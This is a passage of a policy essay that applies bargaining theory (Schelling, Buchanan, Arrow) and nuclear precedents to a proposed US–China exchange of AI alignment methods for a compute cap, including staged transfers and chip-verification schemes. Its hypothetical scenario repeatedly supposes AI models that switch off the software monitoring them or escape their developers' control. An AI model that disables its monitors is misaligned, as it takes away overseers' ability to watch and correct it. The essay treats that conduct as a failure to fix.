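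A threat is harder to believe when the person making it would have no reason to carry it out if it failed. Schelling's examples include threatening to ram a car that does not give way, or to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Carrying out such a threat after it has failed only adds to the damage. A leader with a cost of 3 points faces this problem, because once China has refused, withholding the method would only put Americans in more danger.

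Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined someone trying to pay only $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows the buyer would pay more, so a simple refusal is unconvincing. But suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, and a seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet wouldn't work if the seller could pay the third party to cancel it.

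The other side can bind itself too. Xi could publicly declare that China will never accept a foreign limit on its computing power, so that accepting one later would be humiliating. If Congress had already forbidden the president to share without such a limit, both countries would be stuck and the method would go unused. Schelling observed that both sides then want to undo the commitment but disagree about how, because different ways favour different sides. Washington might decide that a Chinese promise to report incidents counted as restraint. If Beijing expected that, it would have little reason to offer more.

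### The Samaritan's dilemma

James Buchanan, another economist, described a closely related problem in his 1975 essay "The Samaritan's Dilemma". A Samaritan wants to help someone in need but would also like that person to work. The table shows Buchanan's payoffs, as reproduced in Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*. Each person ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

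| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | Samaritan 4, recipient 3 | Samaritan 3, recipient 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | Samaritan 2, recipient 2 | Samaritan 1, recipient 1 |

The Samaritan does better by helping, whether or not the recipient works. The recipient can see this, so he works less and gets his best outcome, while the Samaritan gets only her second best. If she could commit to helping him only if he worked, he would get 3 points for working and 1 for not working, so he would work.

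A leader that would lose little competitive advantage by sharing faces the same problem. It does better by sharing its method whether or not the rival accepts restraint, so the rival has no reason to accept any. To change the rival's mind, the leader would have to withhold the method and put up with a more dangerous rival for a time. Buchanan called the willingness to bear such a loss "strategic courage". According to ProMarket, he thought people had largely lost it because they compare only immediate gains and losses. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage. An American government that shares out of self-interest would have the same difficulty if it were very afraid of Chinese accidents.

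In another version, which Buchanan called passive, the Samaritan prefers not to help a recipient who works but would still help one who doesn't. Sescon compares the Samaritan's position to paying a ransom. If Washington shared methods only when Chinese models looked dangerous, a Chinese company could save money by neglecting its own safety research and waiting for an American fix. But it would be taking a large risk, and its own customers would be the first to suffer from an unsafe model.

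Sescon argues that help causes this problem only when it replaces the recipient's own effort. A farmer who receives more food than he lacks may work fewer hours, but a farmer with unused land who receives a tractor may work more. By the same reasoning, a finished training method might lead a Chinese company to do less safety research, while tools for examining its models might lead it to do more. If so, Washington could share such tools without discouraging Chinese safety research, though it still would not get any restraint in return.

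### Making the threat firmer

Buchanan's remedies were to announce rules in advance and to hand the decision to an agent with instructions to follow them. A law could do both. Congress could ban anyone from giving China certain unpublished alignment methods until China accepted a compute cap, and an agency could enforce the ban. Schelling thought an American president free to negotiate might end up conceding, because other governments would expect him to concede before he let the talks fail. A president bound by law could hold out more convincingly if Congress clearly would not change the law in time.

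The ban would also apply in an emergency. If a Chinese model started to escape its developer's control, American officials might have a fix but be unable to share it. An emergency exception would let them share it, but Schelling warned that visible loopholes make a threat less believable. China might expect Washington to use the exception as soon as the danger became serious.

Beijing also has reason to doubt that American technology controls will last. In May 2025, the new administration wanted to rewrite the Biden administration's rule on AI chip exports, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was weighing replacements. That December, Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Having sold an exemption from one control, the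 United States may find it hard to persuade China that another is not negotiable.

November's rule on overseas data centres also leaves officials a lot of discretion. It applies to centres that provide Chinese companies with "significant volumes" of computing capacity (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026), and the Commerce Secretary can largely decide which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgment as possible, because if carrying out a threat would hurt both sides, both will look for a reason to say the limit has not been reached. A law on alignment methods would be more convincing if it named the methods and stated the cap as a number. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Bessent on AI chip curbs* that Congress is also moving to tighten chip controls, and a statute would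 be harder for a president to trade away than a departmental rule.

Washington might instead threaten to delay. In the example where the United States would lose 3 points by keeping the method for the full two years, it would lose only 0.75 points from a six-month delay, assuming the benefits and harms of sharing are spread evenly over that period. China could more easily believe that Washington would accept the smaller loss. But the delay would also deprive China of only 2 of the 8 points that the method is worth to it, so China would accept only mild restraint to avoid it. The delay would also add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe.

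Schelling recommended penalties that grow over time, and noted that a landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them. The landlord doesn't suffer from the shutoff, but a leader that delays sharing an alignment method faces the same danger as its rival every month. At the end of each month, it still has the same reason to give in.

The leader could also withhold only part of what it knows. Suppose sharing the method's central fix gains the leader 5 points by reducing shared risk and loses it 2 in competition. Sharing the rest of the package, which helps the rival use the fix in commercial products, gains the leader 1 point and loses it 3. Sharing the whole package would leave the leader 1 point better off, so a threat to withhold all of it isn't believable. But the leader could give away the central fix and believably threaten to withhold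 the rest, because sharing the rest would leave it 2 points worse off.

The leader would then be bargaining with the part that most strengthens its rival, which opponents of sharing least want China to have. A fix for failures that mainly hurt Chinese users, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, might be better to withhold. Washington could believably threaten to withhold it even if sharing it would weaken the US competitive position only slightly. That doesn't settle whether withholding it would be right.

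China would also have to be able to tell that research was being withheld. Schelling illustrates the problem with the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 its administrators said they would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to others. But they had not decided how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could check whether a country's aid had been raised or cut, and the announcement was unconvincing. An American threat to share less alignment research would have the same weakness unless both governments knew how much China would otherwise receive.

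If the two countries expected to make many deals, Washington could withhold now to build a reputation for not giving in. In the example, it would forgo the 3 points that the United States gains by sharing after China refuses. Suppose the United States gains 4 points each time China accepts restraint in a later deal. If withholding now had a one-in-four chance of making China accept restraint from then on, it would gain the United States an average of 1 point per later deal. Washington would therefore need to expect more than three later deals for withholding to be worthwhile.

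A threat to withhold can be more believable if it is divided into small steps. Schelling thought that a country receiving foreign aid might doubt a threat to end the programme, because ending it would hurt both governments, but would be more likely to believe a threat to cut a little aid for each small misuse of funds. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled seeing his ideas at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. A few small refusals to share could show that Washington would carry out larger ones. But if safety came to depend on one or two major discoveries, there would be too few deals to build a reputation, and each refusal could be very dangerous.

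Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can stake a reputation only if others can see both the opening offer and the result. If two governments kept an alignment exchange secret, they could not show other countries that they were firm, though they could still show each other.

### How the leverage fades

A believable threat may still achieve little if the rival expects to get the method elsewhere. Suppose the method would be worth 8 points to China over two years, spread evenly, and China would lose 5 points by accepting a two-year cap. China would accept that deal if the leader were its only source. But if it expected its own researchers to find the method in a year, the offer would be worth only 4 points, and it would refuse. Six months of talks would reduce the offer's value to 2 points.

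The threat to withhold might remain just as believable if the leader's period of exclusive knowledge were shorter. A shorter period reduces both the leader's benefit from sharing and the competitive advantage it gives up by sharing. If both fell by half, the leader would have the same reason to withhold as before, but China would have less to fear from a refusal.

The offer could also speed up China's search for a solution. Once Washington says it has a training method that stops models from disabling their monitors, Chinese researchers know the problem can be solved and may put more people to work on it.

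Ordinary business can also spread knowledge. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American companies sell training data to Chinese AI laboratories. If that data included examples of how a well-behaved model should respond, a buyer might learn part of an alignment method from it. Dagher argues that the US government could stop these sales under existing law.

Anyone who knows a method can publish it. If five research groups have it, and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If Washington asked for two years of restraint in exchange for the method, the rival could refuse and would probably still get it within a year.

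### Who controls the knowledge

Washington can't withhold a method that an American company is about to publish, or offer one that a company refuses to hand over. Private companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and their incentives differ from the government's. A company worries about American competitors as well as Chinese ones, so it might keep secret a method that the government would give to China. Or it might publish a method that the government wanted to trade, because publication impresses customers, attracts researchers and lets outsiders find mistakes.

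American companies publish some of their alignment research. The Center for American Progress wants them to publish their latest work, so it evidently thinks they hold some back. The companies are more guarded about how they train their models, as the limits on METR's review showed. A general idea for making models behave better is therefore more likely to be public than the detailed settings that make it work in a company's newest model.

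Those details would probably be Washington's best bargaining material. The companies already have commercial reasons to keep them secret, and China would find them harder to reproduce than a published idea. But the details are also likely to reveal how to build more capable models, and outsiders can't tell how much safety knowledge they contain.

To control the rest, Washington would have to stop companies from publishing. A rule that kept an alignment method from Chinese researchers would also keep it from most American ones, including those at competing companies and universities who might improve it or find its flaws. American models could become less safe as a result. If the rule covered only direct transfers to China, a company could still post the method online, and Washington could no longer threaten to withhold it.

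### Threatening something else

Washington has other ways to put pressure on Beijing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow AI development if the agreement would leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

Refusing to sell chips to China costs American companies revenue but does not by itself make Chinese AI less safe. It may even delay the most dangerous Chinese models, although developers short of chips might spend less of their computing power on safety tests. A leader that withholds chips usually protects its lead, so it has less need to prove it would carry out the threat.

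China may find a US threat to withhold chips easier to believe than a US promise to sell them. On 20 November, Trump said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not mind selling none, while also negotiating a "very comprehensive deal", according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). If Washington would rather not sell chips, China may accept restraint and then never receive them. China has less reason to doubt that the United States would deliver an alignment method, because the United States benefits from sharing it.

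China might also not want the chips enough to slow down for them. When Washington relaxed its controls in December 2025, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not want what it was offered. FDD noted reports that Beijing would limit some of the sales. Yet Xi was asking for looser controls again in September 2026. If China mainly wants to make its own chips, Washington might gain more leverage by restricting the servicing of chipmaking machines. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) writes that American and allied servicing is speeding up China's progress with its own machines.

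Trade threats also invite retaliation. According to RANE (2025), in talks in May and June 2025 China linked its controls on rare earths, which many industries need, to American chip restrictions. China also pressed for access to chip-design software. Schelling noted that adding a second subject to a negotiation can let one side make a threat that would have been useless in separate talks, and China could do this as easily as the United States.

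Washington could give away the alignment methods that it can't believably threaten to withhold and bargain with chips instead, but this could strengthen a rival that then broke the agreement. American policy on chips is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of export controls, and expects a middle path.

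## How knowledge could be exchanged for restraint in stages

Even if China believed a threat to withhold an alignment method, it would find it hard to judge how much restraint the method was worth without seeing it. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, identified this paradox in any sale of information. A buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. If American officials explained their method to prove its value, Chinese engineers could use it and Beijing could still refuse the compute cap. Otherwise, Beijing would be accepting a cap in return for something it had never examined.

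The paradox disappears if the seller keeps legal control over how the information is used, but an American patent would not stop a Chinese company from copying a training method. Arrow suggested that buyers might instead rely on the average value of similar information in the past. If past American methods had halved the failures they were meant to fix, and a new one made a failure a hundred times rarer, China would still offer only as much restraint as an average method was worth. The United States would then have reason to offer its ordinary methods and keep its best ones.

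The problem may be smaller than it looks. Leppälä argues in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that buyers can know beforehand whether information is relevant to them, but not whether the seller has it and will disclose it reliably. A Chinese company whose models switch off the systems that monitor them already has some idea of what a fix would be worth. It needs evidence that the Americans have one, that it works on Chinese models, and that they would hand over all of it.

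The order of the exchange also matters, since the United States could not take its method back. If Washington handed over everything at the start, China would have nothing further to receive in return for restraint. Washington could demand two years of restraint first, but China would then have to trust it to share the method afterward. Dividing the exchange into stages, as the American Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed for atomic energy, limits how much either side can lose at once.

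### Giving away a part to sell the rest

*The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) models an inventor whose knowledge would improve a company's chance of developing a successful product. The inventor first reveals some of the knowledge to two competing companies, which can both use it for free. The companies then bid for the rest. The inventor also puts up a bond, a sum that the winning company keeps if the product earns nothing. An inventor with nothing more to reveal would lose the bond more often than one with a lot to add, so the companies can infer from the free part how much the inventor is holding back.

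Suppose each company would succeed 20% of the time on its own, the inventor's full knowledge would raise that to 60%, and if only one company succeeded, it would earn 100 points. With a bond of 10 points, the inventor has to give away enough knowledge to raise both companies' chances to 40%, and earns 20 points from the rest. With a bond of 5 points, the inventor has to raise their chances to 50% and earns 10 points. With no bond, the inventor has to reveal everything and earns nothing.

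Washington would be in a weaker position than this inventor. China would be the only buyer, so Washington couldn't use competing bids to get better terms, and no court would enforce the bond. A third country could hold a bond instead, such as money that would go to China if the method failed in tests. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) also finds that a seller may do best by giving away some information and selling the rest gradually, and that a third party can help the seller get more for it. A neutral laboratory could examine the American method and tell Beijing whether it worked, but Washington would have to trust the laboratory to keep the method secret.

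### An exchange in eight quarters

An exchange for the hypothetical two-year compute cap might begin with a demonstration. Anton and Yao give the example of an inventor who shows a prototype at a trade show but doesn't let buyers take it apart. American engineers could similarly download an open-weight Chinese model that switches off its monitoring software, apply the fix and run the repaired version on American computers. Chinese engineers could then send it 100,000 tasks of their choosing.

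With the failure rates in the opening example, the original model would switch off its monitor about 100 times and the repaired one about once. The Chinese engineers would then know that the method worked on their own model. They would not receive the repaired weights, because comparing them with the original might reveal what the Americans had done. But they would want proof that the answers came from the repaired model. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that might provide it. These let one side run an agreed program on secret data and prove to the other that the result is genuine.

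The United States could then give China one useful initial finding unconditionally, such as a way to detect that a model is about to disable its monitor, and divide the rest into eight parts. Each quarter, China would keep to the cap, inspectors would check that it had, and the United States would release one part. Suppose each part is worth 1 point to China, and China loses 0.6 points for each quarter under the cap. If the United States failed to deliver a part, China would lose 0.6 points for that quarter, whereas it could lose 4.8 if it had to wait two years to receive all the parts at once. If China left early, it would keep only the initial finding and the parts it had already received.

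Sharing in stages also harms Americans, because Chinese models stay dangerous for longer. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) shows how slow such a transfer can be. In its model, an expert trains a novice who can leave at any time and stays only to learn more. The expert earns the most by giving the novice some knowledge for free and releasing the rest gradually. The published version (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) finds that the free knowledge should let the novice produce about 37% of what a fully trained person could. If both sides discounted the future by 5% a year, transferring the rest would take about twenty years.

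A leader that shared alignment methods at that pace would get a lot of restraint but very little safety. However, it would have reason to share them faster than an ordinary teacher would, because safer Chinese models would also benefit Americans. In an extension of the model, the more the expert benefits from the novice's knowledge, the faster the expert transfers it. Washington could also release the most urgent fixes first, although it would then have less to offer later.

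All of these models depend on the seller being able to divide the knowledge into parts that are useful on their own. That is doubtful for a training method whose core fits on a few pages. If the method worked only when complete, the first seven parts would be useless to China, and it would again have to wait two years to get anything useful. Stages are better suited to a collection of separate methods, or to new versions of a method for each generation of AI models.

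### Why the last stage is the weakest

Both governments would know from the start that the eighth stage was the last. If the United States released the final part first, China could drop the cap because it had nothing more to wait for. If China restrained itself first, the United States would already have everything it was going to get when it decided whether to hand over the part. It would keep the part if it would lose by sharing it. If it would gain by sharing the part anyway, China could ignore the cap in the last quarter and wait to receive it.

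If both sides expect the eighth stage to fail, the earlier stages will fail too, as in the race model when the leader paid in money. Garicano and Rayo's model avoids this problem because the novice can swap cash for the last piece of knowledge at a single moment, whereas China would have to deliver three months of restraint over time.

A continuing flow of new findings would help, because neither side would know which stage was the last. Suppose handing over a part leaves the United States 2 points worse off, after counting the benefit of safer Chinese models, and three months of Chinese restraint leaves it 3 points better off. Each completed stage is then a net gain of 1 point for the United States. Once China has kept to the cap for three months, the United States could avoid the 2-point loss by withholding the part, but it would lose the gains from all later stages if China then ended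 the exchange for good. The United States therefore does at least as well by delivering if it expects at least two more stages on average, which it would if each stage had at least a two-in-three chance of being followed by another.

New models tend to fail in new ways, so alignment researchers will probably keep producing findings worth trading. The exchange would be stronger if Chinese researchers built on the American findings and sent back their own results, because the United States would lose those results too if it broke its word. But if either government thought transformative AI was only a few months away, it might expect the current stage to be the last, and the exchange could collapse when both sides needed it most.

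### Lending a model in place of the method

The United States could avoid much of this problem by renting China an aligned American model one quarter at a time, since it could end access as soon as China broke the cap. But access would do little to make China's own models safer, and they would still switch off their monitors. It would reduce the shared risk only if Chinese organisations used the American model for work they would otherwise have given to a Chinese one. They would be least likely to do so for military planning or work involving state secrets, because they would not want to send that information to American computers. Mistakes in such work could be among the most dangerous.

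Washington could offer access first and the method later. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, consider an inventor who can legally protect one part of an idea but not another. The inventor earns more by selling the protected part first, partly because the proceeds can serve as a bond when selling the other part. If Washington traded access for inspections for a few quarters, inspectors would already be at work before it had to release any part of the method, which it could not take back.

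### What inspectors could check

Before releasing each part, the United States would need to know whether China was keeping to the cap. A country's own reports would not be enough, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods that might work against a powerful state determined to cheat. The table lists the main ones.

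| What the United States would check | Method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Where China's AI chips are | Inspectors count the chips and install cameras | China has to let them in |
| Where China's AI chips are | Chips prove their location by how fast they answer distant servers | A state might extract a chip's secret key and fake its location |
| Whether a large training run is under way | A data centre logs its work, and inspectors rerun a sample | Both sides need a computing facility they trust |
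| Whether a large training run is under way | A tamper-proof processor watches each chip | Engineers still have to design and test it, which might take under two years |
| Whether a tested model is the one in use | Secure hardware runs only code that both sides approve | Existing chips may not withstand a state's attack |

Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain, since only a few companies make them, rather than rely on finding secret data centres. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, also relies on tracking chips to enforce limits on training.

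To detect a forbidden training run, inspectors would check a data centre's records of what its chips had been doing. The owner would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for such a run. This leaves little room for error. Suppose China had a million AI chips, and the cap allowed training runs of up to 100 million chip-hours. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of the roughly 2.2 billion chip-hours available each quarter. If a developer could spread a secret run over the full two years, the share would rise to about 99.4% of the chip-hours in that period.

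A developer could also spread a run over many small data centres, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. One of their more promising ideas is to slow the connections between groups of chips. For example, data could move quickly within a group of 128 chips but only slowly in or out of it. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code. China would need some data centres without slowed connections for the training the cap allowed, and inspectors could concentrate on those.

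Interviews and whistleblower protection could help verify compliance with almost any rule, because employees often know things that records don't show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. If there were several independent checks, China would have to defeat all of them to hide a large violation.

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe needed years of research when they wrote. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes more optimistically that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Even so, a two-year cap might end before the equipment was ready. The early stages would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras and interviews.

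More recent work has not removed this difficulty. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum five days after the Shenzhen summit, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification methods based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. They write that these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries can settle on practical arrangements.

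### Inspections that weaken the country inspected

Inspectors who can expose cheating may also learn things that make a country easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security has prevented many arms agreements. An agreement is possible only if inspections can reveal enough to deter one state from cheating without revealing so much that the other gains by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned.

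The model can show how likely a country must be to detect secret arming for an agreement to hold. Suppose a state loses 1 point per period by arming secretly, has a 10% chance of success, and gains 60 points if it succeeds. If the other side discovered the cheating, the state would lose up to 20 points of benefit from the agreement. Points in the next period are worth 95% as much as points now. The agreement can then hold if the other side has about a 16% chance of detecting secret arming in each period. If success were worth 100 points, the other side would need about a 39% chance. Because transformative AI could be extremely valuable, satellites and spies might not be enough, and China might have to let inspectors in.

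According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without inspectors.

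A training run is much harder to monitor from outside than a battleship. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power consumption would reveal what chips were doing if a state tried to hide it. But inspectors inside a Chinese data centre might also learn what the army ran there, which would add to Beijing's suspicion of spying.

Some forms of checking ease the trade-off because they reveal very little. A chip could report only its general location. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo recommends the two sides agree on a narrow set of claims to check, while keeping model weights, training data and customers' data secret. This would reveal far less than the total research transparency that Plan A would require. But Washington would have to accept that the listed claims were enough, and Beijing would have to be sure that the equipment revealed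 nothing else.

### What transparency is worth

Transparency could also show each country how capable the other's AI is, which may not make a race safer. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager model two states that can each improve their chance of winning a race by giving up some safety. A state can be careful if it learns its rival is far behind, but it has more reason to give up safety if it learns its rival is close.

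In the simplest case, where even a tiny lead guarantees victory, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster equals its lead in capability divided by enmity (how bad it is to lose), up to a maximum of 100%. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 means a 75% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 means a 25% chance. A leader that is ahead by 0.8 or more takes no risk.

Luck also affects the outcome of most races. The model has a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In the main comparison, revealing both states' capabilities reduces the overall risk when decisiveness is below 6 and increases it when decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 has about a 65% chance of winning.

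The Cold War offers examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented some of that rush. But the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the country's space programme was further along than Americans had thought. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, gave new urgency to the American satellite programme.

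American companies might therefore become more careful if inspectors found Chinese AI nine months behind, but less careful if it were only two months behind. However, the model doesn't include an agreement to limit the race. If both countries had accepted a cap, they would be less free to respond to bad news by speeding up. Washington could also ask for evidence that China was obeying the cap and using the American fix, without asking about its best models' other capabilities. That kind of transparency is more useful to the exchange and gives each side less reason to race.

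### What the leader would have to promise

China would need assurance that the American method was complete and contained no hidden weakness, and that the United States would not use inspections to plan attacks. Chinese engineers could test each part of the method on a small model before using it widely, but they could not easily tell whether the Americans were withholding a better method.

A harder problem is what the United States would do with its lead. Under the hypothetical bargain, American companies could keep training larger models while Chinese companies could not. Patell and Guest (2026) fear that a rival might attack first if it expected the United States to gain overwhelming power. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. By restraint they mean limits on how a country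 uses AI, not on how fast it develops it.

The United States could make breaking its word more damaging to itself, for example by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. It could also try to make itself unable to threaten them, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and changing the government's procedures for using powerful systems. More speculative options include systems that automatically lose some abilities over time.

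Patell and Guest give two main reasons China might not believe such promises. A penalty that looks large today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. American intentions might also change, because a new president could take office or the current one could become more aggressive as the country gained power. A promise made at the first stage of an exchange might therefore look much weaker by the eighth.

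A modest assurance might still be enough if China was unsure that AI could give any country such power, or that the United States would want to use it this way. Patell and Guest point out that the assurance would need to last only until the rival caught up or gained some other advantage. But a compute cap would make China catch up more slowly, so the longer Washington wanted the cap to last, the longer its promises would have to remain believable.

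## What nuclear and influenza bargains show

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to share its knowledge of atomic energy and eventually give up its bombs. In return, other countries, above all the Soviet Union, would renounce atomic weapons and put their most dangerous nuclear work under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study this proposal, the Baruch Plan, for lessons about technologies such as AI. They consider it a rare case of influential people seriously thinking about giving up their country's technological monopoly.

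### Atomic secrets in stages

Scientists had pressed for international control before anyone had tested a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill of an arms race in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy in December 1945, and in March 1946 an American committee, advised by J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts, finished a detailed plan. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the commission, changed the plan significantly before presenting it in June.

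Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect other nuclear activities. Baruch added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, beginning with what other governments needed to discuss controls. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

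This order suited Washington. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop trying to build a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Within days, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out how to check compliance. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

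Stages protect both sides only if they are of roughly equal value. The stage that mattered most to Moscow, American disarmament, came last. An alignment exchange would have the same flaw if the United States gave China minor findings for seven quarters and withheld the method China wanted until the eighth.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better stages would have saved the plan. They call its failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. Some of the plan's American supporters had been cautious or cynical from the start.

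American knowledge was also a weak inducement. The basic science was widely known, Soviet spies had worked inside the American bomb project, and Moscow had sped up its own programme after Hiroshima. A government that expected to build a bomb within a few years had little reason to accept foreign control of its nuclear industry in order to learn how.

Moscow could believe Washington's threat to keep its secrets if the talks failed, because Americans would not have been safer with the Soviet Union knowing how to build a bomb. The plan failed anyway. A threat to withhold an alignment method is harder to believe, but Washington could ask for much less in return, because a two-year compute cap would leave China in charge of its own AI industry.

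AI would be harder to control in several other ways. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most of it, that it is already worth a lot of money, and that outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than work on AI. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops being useful. China would therefore give up more by agreeing to stay behind in AI.

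They also see some reasons for hope, because today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and their interests are less directly opposed. But they wrote that in 2021, before the United States began restricting China's access to AI chips. They warn against reading too much into a single failure, since one large shock could have changed the outcome.

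### Civilian nuclear help and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep their arsenals. Under Article II, all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that their nuclear work is peaceful. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members are expected to help one another with it.

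People often describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a trade of civilian technology for restraint and transparency. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* calls the right to peaceful use "part of the bargain". Dane Swango's *The United States and the Role of Nuclear Co-operation and Assistance in the Design of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2014) doubts that there was such a bargain. The United States had been helping other countries with civilian nuclear technology since the 1950s, so many of them did not need to sign the treaty to get it.

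The text of Article IV also makes a poor contract. It calls for the "fullest possible" exchange of technology. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* argues that this wording lets a supplier limit its help, and that no member has to provide any particular technology to another. If so, a country that gave up nuclear weapons could not say exactly what it was owed. China would be in a similar position if it accepted a cap in return for "cooperation on alignment" rather than a specific method.

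If Swango is right, countries that joined the treaty must have had other reasons, such as wanting their neighbours to renounce nuclear weapons too. The treaty would then be better evidence that countries will accept restraint in return for others' restraint than in return for knowledge.

A more serious criticism of nuclear aid is that it spread the ability to build bombs. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that civilian nuclear help makes countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. This was true even of help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. He argued that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

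Two other studies narrow down the kind of help that matters. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries were more likely to get nuclear weapons if they had received the most sensitive help, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material or the plants that make it. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries were more likely to pursue a bomb if they had received technical aid related to nuclear fuel from the International Atomic Energy Agency itself.

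These studies can't easily separate the effect of aid from the motives of the countries that asked for it. A government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to request a reactor. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* takes the opposite view from Fuhrmann. A civilian programme makes it easier to build a bomb, but it also attracts attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to discover, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

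Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, defends conditional aid. After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers offered nuclear assistance only to countries that joined nonproliferation agreements, and her case studies show that the offer persuaded countries to join. Once they were members, they had more to lose if they later decided to build a bomb. She concludes that nuclear assistance has done far more for nonproliferation than studies of its dangers suggest.

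Both findings could be true, because the aid may raise the risk that a country builds a bomb while the condition attached to it lowers that risk. Suppose nuclear help raises a country's chance of building a bomb from 4% to 6%, and joining the treaty halves the chance with or without help. A country that joins in exchange for help then has a 3% chance, which is lower than the 4% it started with. Supporters of conditional sharing make the same argument when they say a compute cap could offset the dangers of giving China an alignment method.

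North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying nuclear reactors. The offer was enough to get North Korea to sign, but the Soviet Union never delivered the reactors, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

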